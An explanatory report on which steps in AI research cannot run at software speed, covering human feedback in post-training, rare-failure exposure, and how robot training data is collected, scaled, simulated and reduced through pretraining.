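# Robots, human feedback and real-world use as slow steps in AI research

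## Which parts of AI development cannot run at software speed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is mostly work at a computer. Researchers write code, train a model (a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until its outputs fit a set of examples), test it, and begin again with a changed design. Faster software or more chips shorten each of these steps. In other steps, called *laboratory-like bottlenecks*, people or physical processes set the pace rather than computation, as in a laboratory science. A person has to steer a robot arm through a task before the task can be recorded. People have to read two answers before they can say which is better. A company learns how its product fares with customers only after they have used it for a while.

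These slow steps matter more as AI systems take on more of the research. The AI company Anthropic reports that its models already lead about a quarter of its research and development, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If these systems come to write code and run experiments many times faster than people do, the steps they cannot speed up will take up a growing share of research time.

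### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, explains that developers build general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in overlapping stages. They first collect and clean text, images and other data. They filter web pages with software, but labelling examples still takes a good deal of human labour. The model is then pretrained on billions or trillions of examples, from which it picks up broad knowledge. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but it requires no work from people outside the data centre while it runs.

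Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, relies partly on human work, and Bengio and colleagues call it "highly labour-intensive". People may write example answers for the system to imitate. They may also mark which of two outputs they prefer so that training can favour the preferred kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without using human time, and artificially generated examples are reducing the labour further. Developers alternate between training and evaluation until the model meets their specifications. Evaluation runs at software speed when the tests are automatic, but not when it asks people for their opinion. After release, developers monitor real use and make corrections as fast as users generate evidence.

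*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the schedule for one openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). Pretraining took about 47 days. Post-training took the other nine, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. In the first post-training stage, they tried four settings side by side for 36 hours, then spent half a day evaluating and combining the results. The last stage took about five days, including at least one lost to technical faults. The schedule includes no time spent waiting for human raters. The 56 days also exclude the team's earlier work developing its recipe on smaller models.

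*RSI Arena* set aside time for human feedback. In autumn 2026, ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model, had six days to post-train the same base model. No person chose the data or wrote the training code. Then, for four days, visitors to a conference and a website compared the resulting models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They cast 1,685 votes, and 1,291 passed the organisers' checks. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models improved relative to a reference model that the chip company NVIDIA had post-trained from the same base, while scores on automatic benchmarks hardly changed. The votes therefore seem to have contained information that the benchmarks missed. It's hard to say how much, because no agent trained for the extra three days without votes.

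The voting took four days and the training took nine. However, one agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, ended its first session after 12 hours, and voters rated its model above two others that had used about fifty times as much computing. At that agent's pace, the voting takes eight times as long as the training.

### Experiments, chips and queues

AI companies spend most of their research computing budget on finding out what to train. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, compared three companies' total spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest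 went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

The estimates have wide error bars because they rest on assumptions about chip prices and how efficiently each company used its chips. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Still, even the highest of the three figures is under a quarter, so it seems safe to conclude that the shares are small.

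The finding shows that development is mainly trial and error, but it counts only trial and error on chips, not payments to annotators and robot operators. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai computing costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, so human data can't be the largest expense at those companies. Expense is a poor guide to delay, however, because a study that follows people for six months takes six months whatever it costs.

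A shortage of chips also makes researchers wait. One agent's job in *RSI Arena* spent 30 hours and 43 minutes in the cluster's queue. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate from May 2026 that global demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Chips are made in factories, so this limit is also physical in a loose sense, but developers can ease it by using more efficient software, which gets the same result from fewer chips, or by buying or renting more chips. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Frontier training runs have become longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, Epoch AI finds, and runs beyond about nine months are probably not worthwhile, but a developer who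 reaches that point can train on more chips instead.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask how long each would take if every chip ran ten times faster. Olmo 3's 56 days would shrink to about six, crashes aside, but the four days of voting in *RSI Arena* would not get any shorter.

### What money can and cannot hurry

The voting would have gone faster with more voters, but not with faster chips. This is a *throughput limit*, a limit on how much data people or machines can gather per week, which more people, robots or money can raise. Robot data is the standard example. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a robotics company's announcement from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of recorded object handling, with over 10,000 more arriving each week from thousands of devices and robots. At 10,000 hours a week, a collection of that size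 takes 27 weeks to build, or less than three with ten times the collectors. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. More money doesn't raise the rate immediately, because recruiting people and building equipment also take time. Generalist AI, for example, had to design hardware and lay internet lines.

A *duration limit* is a wait that more people or money cannot shorten. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) reports an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms received Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot inside the programs they used for email, documents and meetings. The firms kept to that assignment for six months so that people had time to explore the tool and fit it into their work. Including 70,000 workers would have made the estimates more precise but no faster to obtain,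 because nobody can observe a worker's sixth month with a tool before that month arrives. A two-month study would finish sooner, but it would measure the tool's effects only up to the second month. Three training runs as long as Olmo 3's fit into six months, so a developer may well have replaced a model before a six-month study of it ends.

More funding lets researchers run more studies in parallel, but it can't shorten a series in which each study's design depends on the previous result. For example, four six-month studies run in sequence take two years.

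The third case is the *exposure limit*, the amount of real use needed before a rare event is likely to show up. Suppose a system fails on average once in a million uses, and each use is independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p = 0.000001 is the chance of failure per use. Ten thousand uses, a large test by most standards, give a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A million uses give 63%, and it takes about three million to reach 95%.

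Three million uses take 300 days at 10,000 uses a day, and 30 days at 100,000 a day. Spending more on engineers doesn't shorten that time, but spending that brings in users does. Wider use makes the failure appear earlier without making it rarer. Three million uses produce three failures on average at either rate, and those failures happen to real users. If a problem develops only after months of use by the same person, finding it also takes those months, however many new users join.

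| Step | Time needed | Time with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 hours of robot data at 10,000 hours a week | 27 weeks | under 3 weeks |
| Effects on workers after six months with a tool | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Three million real uses at 10,000 a day | 43 weeks | about 4 weeks if use grows tenfold, otherwise 43 |

### Existing stocks and new flows

Language models largely escaped the throughput limit in pretraining because the data already existed. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. That is about a thousand times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the largest current models use tens of trillions of tokens. People wrote this text over many years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so developers had a stock of data they could train on as fast as their chips allowed.

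Robotics has no comparable public stock, so someone has to produce the data for the purpose. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while the machine records its own movements. Each hour of data takes an hour of the robot's time and an hour of the person's, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings prove useful. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, judges that matching NVIDIA's million-hour collection by teleoperation would take decades. That depends on the number of robots, which O'Shei does not give. Fifty robots working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to record a million hours, and 500 robots would need one.

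Data that takes a long time to record can be reused once it exists. NVIDIA's collection consists of video and motion tracking from people doing tasks with their own hands. In November 2026 the company released a tenth of it, so other laboratories can now quickly copy what took 100,000 hours to record and use it repeatedly. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this point about experiments in general: running more of them takes more computing, but each can use the same data.

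Human judgements of a model's output are less reusable. The first round of votes in *RSI Arena* could help train the second set of models but couldn't be used to rate them, because those models gave new answers. Huang and colleagues had to collect 1,444 more votes in a second round. As long as human judgement is the measure of success, people will have to spend some time judging each new version.

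### What AI research itself needs

A slow step may hold back AI research as a whole or only one use of AI. A company needs recordings of hands or grippers folding laundry to build a laundry robot, but not to find a better way of training language models. If the recordings take five years, laundry robots are late while the research carries on. Forethought builds much of its case on this separation. AI research happens in AI companies' own offices and data centres, so they can freely watch an AI researcher fail and design training to fix the fault. Data about other jobs can come afterwards. Forethought suggests that for most jobs, 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing head cameras would supply about 300 years of experience in four months. That is a throughput limit again, provided that employers agree to share the footage, which Forethought treats as the larger uncertainty.

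The same essay concedes that AI research may have its own data problem. Code is abundant, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiments are worth running. Skills that models learn by trial and error on practice tasks still seem to carry over poorly to new tasks. If that is right, companies may have to record their researchers at work or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. AI research would then have to wait for people to produce this new data.

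Some steps, such as the voting in *RSI Arena*, can count as part of research or part of an application, depending on the developer's goal. A model that only has to write faster training code can learn from programs that time the code rather than from votes. But if the developer wants an assistant that people find useful, people's opinions of it are part of the result.

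## How is robot training data collected, and how fast?

Robots learn to handle objects mostly from recordings of the task. An operator can make these recordings by steering an expensive machine, or a shopkeeper can make them by wearing a camera on his head. Using a head camera is far cheaper and faster, but the recordings match the robot's movements less closely.

### What one example contains

Potter explains that any existing text can be a training example for a language model, which receives the first part and predicts what follows. A robot's training example pairs what the robot sensed at one moment with what it did next. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical format. The robot arm receives a colour image from a fixed camera and another from a camera on its wrist, along with a distance measurement for each pixel and the positions of its joints. The action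 is seven numbers, which set how far the hand moves in three directions, how far it turns about three axes, and whether the gripper opens or closes.

In training, the model takes in the sensor readings and outputs a predicted action. Software measures how far the prediction is from the recorded action and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, which means training on demonstrations. A camera taking 30 frames a second captures 1,800 frames in a minute, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a minute of recording contains much less information than 1,800 unrelated frames would.

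This method needs data on the robot's actions as well as images. A video of hands folding a shirt contains no joint angles for a robot arm, so software has to estimate them, and the estimates can be wrong.

### Ways to record a task

Teleoperation avoids that problem because the operator steers the robot itself, so every recorded movement is one the robot can make. In the Mobile ALOHA project (Stanford, 2024), researchers strapped themselves in behind a robot's arms and moved them like a puppet's. After about 50 runs through a task in one setting, the robot could learn to do it alone.

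The drawback is speed, because the amount of data grows only in line with human time and can never exceed 24 hours per robot per day (Sartor and Thompson, 2024, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*). The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, who makes a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee hundreds of times a day. After each pour he empties the mug back into the pot by hand, and when he spills he deletes the record. His employer, the startup Encord, charges clients up to $1,000 per hour of data. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so delicate work is hard to record this way.

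People can record demonstrations without a robot by doing the task with a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper that has a camera attached. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used such a device to record two tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people made about 3,200 demonstrations in one afternoon, or about 800 each. If the afternoon lasted five hours, each person made one about every 22 seconds.

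The recordings match the robot well because the gripper has the same shape as the robot's, although a person can reach places that the robot's arm can't. Software works out the gripper's path from the camera's view, and about 90% of the recordings in the study were usable. The software loses track of the gripper in dark rooms, in front of blank walls, and when a large object such as a door fills the picture, so Lin and colleagues avoided tasks like opening drawers.

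People recording egocentric video, which is filmed from the wearer's own viewpoint, use their bare hands. One woman in India earns just over $2 for an hour of video, according to *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (Hürriyet Daily News). Her $2 is only a wage, while Encord's $1,000 price also has to cover robots, premises and checking, so the true cost difference is smaller than 500 to one, though probably still very large. People also work at normal speed when recording this video, often during a job they would be doing anyway.

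Such video doesn't record force or grip, and a human hand has different joints from a robot's. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, used software to locate 21 points on the hand in each frame and then fitted them to a robot hand with 22 movable joints. When the researchers left out the fingers and trained only on wrist movements, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

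Robots can also record their own attempts. The data then matches the robot exactly and nobody has to steer it, but many early attempts fail, and a person or program has to score them. Google tried this in 2016 with an "arm farm", in which up to 14 robot arms made over 800,000 attempts to pick up objects in about two months. Grasping suited the method because software could check whether the gripper had closed on something. Other tasks go more slowly. A robot gathering data in a Beijing apartment spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing, according to the news site Rest of World.

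University groups later pooled their recordings. Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, contains over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, but Lin and colleagues note that a robot trained on it still needed new data for each new place. DROID, released in 2024, contains 350 hours of recordings, which 50 people in several countries took a year to collect. Generalist AI collects 10,000 hours a week, so it gathers that much in about six hours.

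### How much more data helps

Lin and colleagues studied how many places and objects a robot needs in its training data before it can do one task anywhere. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations, mainly of pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment, they paired each of 32 places with a different object and trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these pairs. They tested the models in eight new places, with two new objects in each. Testers scored every step of the task, and the model for each run was chosen at random, which limited the testers' bias.

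The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law, a curve on which each doubling of the data shrinks the shortfall by the same proportion. For the mouse task it was

shortfall = 1.263 × n^(−0.683),

where n is the number of place-and-object pairs. Each doubling of n cuts the shortfall by about 38%. With 32 pairs the formula gives a shortfall of 0.12, and getting down to 0.01 would take 1,191 pairs. Nobody has checked that prediction, and the curve rests on six points.

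With 32 pairs, more demonstrations in the same places stopped improving performance after about 1,600, or 50 per pair. Using that approach, the team reached success rates between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks in places the robot had never been. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore send people to more kitchens and offices rather than keep them longer in one. Generalist AI also reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published comparison is weaker evidence because models trained on eight different datasets differed by less than 5% in prediction error.

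The study also needed over 15,000 test runs on physical robots, which would take 250 hours of robot time at one minute each. A developer can test a language model on thousands of questions at once, but testing robots in parallel requires more robots and more people to reset the scene.

Other robot studies show a similar pattern. Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers and found that robot performance generally follows power laws and improves faster with scale than language model performance does. The comparison with language models is shaky, though, because only 13% of the papers had tested scale at all, and the review accepted curves with as few as three data points.

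Zheng and colleagues tested whether robots also improve with more egocentric video, the cheap kind of data. They trained versions of one model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of it, then gave each version up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task for five tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. The score gives partial credit, such as 0.4 just for picking up a pair of tongs, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. Each doubling of the video added about 0.1 on average. At that pace a perfect score would take roughly 160,000 hours, but gains usually shrink as a score nears its maximum.

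They also measured how well each version predicted hand movements in videos it had not trained on. The error fit a straight line against the logarithm of the hours almost perfectly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D).

Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but their formula then gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. They probably meant thousands of hours, since the error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the tested range. Even so, the formula reaches zero at about three million hours, so the actual error has to level off before that.

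Video reduced the amount of robot data needed but didn't eliminate it. In another experiment, the team added four hours of robot recordings and 50 hours of people doing the same kinds of tabletop task, filmed with the same camera arrangement. The robot then received a single demonstration of a new task, plus 100 demonstrations by people for each object. It folded shirts with 88% success and unscrewed bottle caps with 55%. Models trained without the large video collection or without the matched recordings failed.

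Generalist AI's evidence comes from a much larger collection, the 270,000 hours behind its GEN-0 model. The company trained models on different amounts of this data and then trained each further on 16 sets of tasks, among them building with Lego and packing fast food. The error in predicting the next action fell as

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The value of α matters a great deal. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is four times as much if α is 0.5 and about 1,000 times as much if α is 0.1. A predictable curve lets a company budget for its data, but the budget may still be enormous.

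The benefit of more data also depends on model size. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) soon stopped improving as they were given more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

Lower prediction error may not mean a better robot. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that the two often don't go together, while Zheng and colleagues found that they did across their own range of data. Tests on real robots are therefore better evidence than the smooth prediction-error curves. Generalist AI ran such tests as blind comparisons and found that more general data raised success rates even when the robot had only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came with over 550 hours of task recordings, so general data evidently hadn't replaced them.

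### When the task needs precision

A factory robot may do one job in one place, where variety matters less than accuracy. Xu and colleagues studied how much data accuracy costs, using over 100 training runs in simulation. In their main task a robot arm pushes a square peg into a square hole, and the precision P is the clearance between the two in millimetres. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

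log(N) = m / (P − c) + n,

where m and n are fitted constants and c is the finest clearance the system can ever reach. As P approaches c the fraction grows without limit, and N grows even faster because the formula gives only its logarithm. For the peg task c was 2.35 mm. The table uses the fitted constants, with logarithms to base 2, the base at which the study's numbers agree with one another.

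| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations far beyond anything the team trained on. If they are right, teaching a robot to put one peg into one kind of hole would take 29 million demonstrations. At 30 seconds each, those would fill about 240,000 hours, almost as much as the whole GEN-0 collection.

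An engineer would improve the system rather than collect that much data, because it takes less work. The wrist camera, for example, lowered c by 1.5 mm; without it, c was 3.85 mm. Changing the demonstrations helped too. The original demonstrations came from a computer script that made small corrections at the mouth of the hole, which made learning harder because similar images led to different movements. Another script pushed the peg straight in. It succeeded only about half the time at 5 mm, but after the team discarded its failures, c fell to 1.27 mm.

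The study included no tests on physical robots, and its models were not pretrained on a large, general dataset. A pretrained model might need far fewer demonstrations. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more hours of training data alone will produce a robot that can assemble electronics.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley and the company Ambi Robotics, argues that robots are very short of data. The estimate of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) has been widely repeated. Three months later, Generalist AI announced GEN-0 under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The two claims are based on different measures, though they contradict each other if taken literally.

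Van der Hoeven explains in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* that Goldberg's figure of about 100,000 years is the time a person would need to read the text used to train large language models. The figure is about right, since a person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time, close to the tens of trillions of tokens in the largest training sets. In the abstract of a talk at NYU, Goldberg describes converting images into time as well.

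By that measure, GEN-0's 270,000 hours amount to only 31 years, and at 10,000 hours a week Generalist AI would need about 1,700 years to record the rest. But the measure is based on how much data language models had, and a robot may need more or less. An hour of reading is about 14,000 words, while an hour of robot data is a continuous stream of images and movements. Nobody has established how to convert between the two.

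The text under Generalist AI's heading describes how much data the company has and how quickly more arrives, not how much it needs. The company's own curves count against the heading because they show error still falling as data grows, which means more data would still help. It would be fairer to say that robot data is no longer limited to the size of a university project. Goldberg still described a massive shortage in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published two months after GEN-0.

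The amount of data a robot needs depends on what it is for. An afternoon's recording was enough for a robot to succeed about nine times in ten at folding towels in unfamiliar rooms. The dispute is about robots that can do almost anything anywhere. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect large-scale training to produce humanoid robots that work as surgeons or butlers within a few years, while other roboticists would rather program robots for particular jobs with conventional engineering. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the data-heavy approach is "not a super-crazy idea" but "very unproven". That seems about right, because none of the scaling studies tested a robot on arbitrary tasks in arbitrary places.

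### The people who make the recordings

Generalist AI collects 10,000 hours of recordings a week. That would take 250 people recording for 40 hours each, or 500 if only half of their recordings were usable. The company's limit is recording speed rather than computing. Its system can take in 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, so one pass through all 270,000 hours takes four and a half days, while recording them at the current rate would take 27 weeks.

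The Chinese online retailer JD.com plans to collect data much faster. Rest of World reports that it is working with the city of Suqian to produce 10 million hours of data in two years, or about 96,000 hours a week. That would take 2,400 people working full time. JD.com instead plans to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people, so each person would need to supply only about 17 hours. A woman in Shandong province who films her housework for six hours a day earns 20 yuan, or $3, an hour. At that wage, 10 million hours would cost $30 million. At Encord's top price for teleoperated data, they would cost $10 billion, as much as investors put into robotics in 2026 by the Miami Herald's figure. This difference in cost probably explains why companies have turned to head cameras.

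China still uses teleoperation on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), local governments have set up dozens of robot training centres, and one company employs hundreds of young people who wear virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons, frames that track their limb movements. A centre in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and contains full-size copies of 16 settings, including homes and factories, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025).

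US companies tend to record the expensive data near their engineers and look abroad for cheaper labour. Encord has built a furnished home and a copy of a data centre's server rack in Hayward, California, where operators plug cables into small sockets all day. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robot arms in Massachusetts, but people in Mexico and the Philippines control many of them over the internet. Instawork, a staffing company in San Francisco, pays market vendors in Bengaluru to wear head cameras while they serve customers (Kava, 2026, *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*).

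Not everyone in India who makes these recordings has agreed to it or receives extra pay. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur for $90 a month, about 40 cents an hour. She had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her what it was for. A Guardian investigation, summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, reported that factories received money for the footage while many workers did not fully know how buyers would use it. If workers or governments insist on consent and a share of the payment, the cheapest hours of footage will cost more and perhaps become scarcer.

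Companies also can't collect every kind of recording where wages are low. Objectways, which collects data in Karur, pays Americans to film their housework too. Many Indian households eat from steel plates, and a robot that has learned to grip steel may crush the ceramic plates common in American kitchens. Such differences are important given the finding that variety matters more than repetition, but companies need owners' permission to record in varied places. Forethought's doubts about whether employers would share footage seem justified. Carson Lin, who supplies data from factories in Dongguan, finds that some owners fear the equipment will slow their workers down. He pays the owners for the data and tells them that trained robots will one day work in their factories.

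## How far can simulation and pretrained models reduce the need for real robots?

Companies would need fewer recordings if robots could practise in simulation or learn each new task from less data. Simulation already replaces nearly all real practice for walking. It has also begun to work well for handling objects, but mainly rigid ones. One company reports that pretraining has cut the robot data needed for some simple tasks to about an hour, though the pretraining itself used half a million hours of recordings.

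### Practising in a simulator

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move. It stores the shape and mass of each part, calculates the forces over a tiny time step, updates the positions, and repeats. A policy, the model that turns sensor readings into movements, controls the simulated robot. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts with nearly random movements and a program scores the results, for example by adding points for walking at the requested speed and subtracting them for falling. Training software then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely.

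In simulation, nobody has to steer the robot or pick it up after a fall, and one graphics chip can simulate thousands of copies at once. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 4,096. Even at the speed of a real robot, that many copies would collect over 1,000 hours of practice in 15 minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that a team at Amazon trained a humanoid to walk in that time on a single consumer graphics card. The team showed the results on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

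A simulator can also produce demonstrations for imitation learning. It stores the exact position of every object, so a scripted planner can select a grasp, calculate a path and record the movement without an operator.

### Why a policy can fail outside

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the problem, define it as

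G = |J_sim − J_real|,

where J is the policy's expected total score in each setting. They trace much of the gap to contact. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces stick and then slip. To save computing time, simulators use simplified contact points and friction rules. Most also treat objects as perfectly rigid, which is a poor description of a shirt. Simulated cameras leave out lens flare and much of the noise, and simulated motors respond instantly and never suffer from a weak battery.

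Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse, because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator. If simulated friction is too high, the policy may learn a grasp that would slip on a real cup.

Simulators also supply information that a real robot lacks. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with robot hands, points out that simulators often give the policy an object's exact position, which a real robot has to estimate. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, the real robot couldn't measure its forward speed, so the team set that input to zero and let the policy infer the speed from its recent readings.

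Some faults show up only on real robots. In *HuMBLE* (2026), simulated humanoids learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robots often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The team fixed the problem by adding random bumps to the simulated ground.

### Varying the simulation

Adding bumps is an example of *domain randomisation*, in which developers vary the simulator's settings during training. They don't need to know the exact friction of a floor if the policy has learned to cope with a range that includes it. *PRIOR* (2026) varied friction between 0.2 and 1.5, added or removed up to 5 kg of load, and set the mass of each body part between 80% and 120% of its nominal value.

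Too much variation can make a robot learn a skill badly. In *HuMBLE*, training began on flat ground so that the robot could learn the intended style of walking before training moved to rough terrain. Randomisation is also limited to what the simulator can represent, so varying the friction of a rigid block won't teach a robot how cloth folds.

Walking suits this method because most of the contact is between two feet and the ground, and a robot can do a lot of it without recognising objects. In *Push the Limit* (2026), a full-size humanoid learned to sprint and take sharp corners in simulation, then did both in the real world without any training on the real robot. Developers still need a real robot to find faults like the stiff ankles, but they don't need thousands of hours of recorded walking.

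### Handling objects

Handling objects has been harder, and until recently developers generally used simulated data for narrow tasks or mixed it with real data. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether simulation alone could be enough. The team generated 1.7 million demonstrations with scripted planners and trained its model, MolmoBot, on them without any real robot data. In 120 real trials of picking up objects and putting them down, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. π0.5, a model that the US company Physical Intelligence trained on over 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

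The simulated data probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The team also trained a model with the design of π0.5's predecessor on the same data, and it scored 46.5%, which is too close to π0.5's 39.2% to be a clear difference over 120 trials. MolmoBot's better score may owe a lot to the newer vision-language model it was built on. Even so, it is impressive to match a model trained on 10,000 hours of real recordings without using any real recordings.

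*Zero-HLM* (2026) found something similar for humanoids that walk and handle objects. With 100 simulated demonstrations per task, the success rate on real robots averaged 43.3% over three tasks, compared with 46.7% with 100 real demonstrations. With 800 simulated demonstrations, it rose to 66.7%. If a simulated demonstration is nearly as useful as a real one, simulation has a clear advantage because it can produce many more of them.

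MolmoBot's tasks involved only rigid objects and hinged ones such as doors and cabinets. *MolmoB0T* describes soft objects and tasks with a lot of contact as open problems, and suggests focusing real data collection on what simulators can't handle.

### Rebuilding real scenes

Developers can also narrow the gap by making the simulation resemble a particular place. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (November 2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues gave much of this work to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent builds a digital copy of a scene from photographs or video, tries out the objects in it and corrects errors. It can then create variants with different objects, layouts and lighting.

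To test the digital copies, the team trained a policy for each of five tasks on 60 real demonstrations. It then improved each policy with an equal amount of practice data from either the real robot or the digital copy. The table shows success rates over 30 real trials per task.

| Task | 60 demonstrations only | With real practice | With simulated practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 66.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
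| Stacking cups | 53.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Inserting a gear | 43.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Pulling out a tissue and wiping | 46.7% | 60% | 70% |
| Tightening a bottle cap | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Altogether, the policies succeeded in 79 of 150 trials before practice, 127 after real practice and 137 after simulated practice. If real and simulated practice were equally good, a difference of ten or more successes would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the safest reading is that they worked about equally well. But the simulated copies have to be accurate in the details that affect the task. A rival system rebuilt the gears without teeth, and practicing with them left the success rate at 40%, no better than before.

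Gu and colleagues also used the cup-stacking task to study which kind of simulated data to add. More demonstrations in a fixed set of scenes helped at first, but the gains levelled off. Demonstrations that corrected the policy's failures then raised success further. When the team held the total at 1,000 demonstrations and increased the number of scenes from 10 to 1,000, performance in 100 new scenes kept improving. Lin and colleagues found something similar with real rooms, where new places helped more than extra demonstrations in the same ones.

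*MolmoB0T* reports the opposite for picking up objects. Success rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 50,000, while adding environments made little difference. This may be because MolmoBot's vision model had already been trained on so many images that it learned little from new backgrounds. Each environment also contained several rooms, so even the smallest set was varied. Each finding comes from a single task, so it is too early to generalize from either.

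### Learning to predict video

Engineers write the rules of a physics simulator, whereas a *learned world model* is trained on recordings to predict what a camera will show next, given the current image and an action or instruction. With a learned model, engineers don't have to write equations for cloth or water, but the model can produce videos of things that couldn't happen.

NVIDIA used generated data of this kind to teach its GR00T N1.5 model eight new actions, with 50 synthetic recordings for each. NVIDIA reports that the robot succeeded in pressing a button 90% of the time, pouring water 55% and moving a computer mouse 15%, and that the average was 47%. That is impressive for actions nobody had demonstrated by teleoperation, but far from dependable.

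A world model can also help while the robot is working. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can receive generated pictures of how the scene should look after the next step, such as a towel with one fold in it. The policy then generates movements to match the picture.

### Less data for each new task

Pretraining is another way to address the data problem, because one large set of recordings can be used for every new task. Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, in April 2026. The company pretrained it on half a million hours of recordings from people with wearable devices and none from robots, then added about one hour of robot data per task. The results below come from the company itself.

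| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are better evidence for pretraining because they compare versions of the same model with and without it. More data doesn't fully explain the results in the last column, because GEN-1 also used different training methods and learned from its own practice. Generalist AI acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

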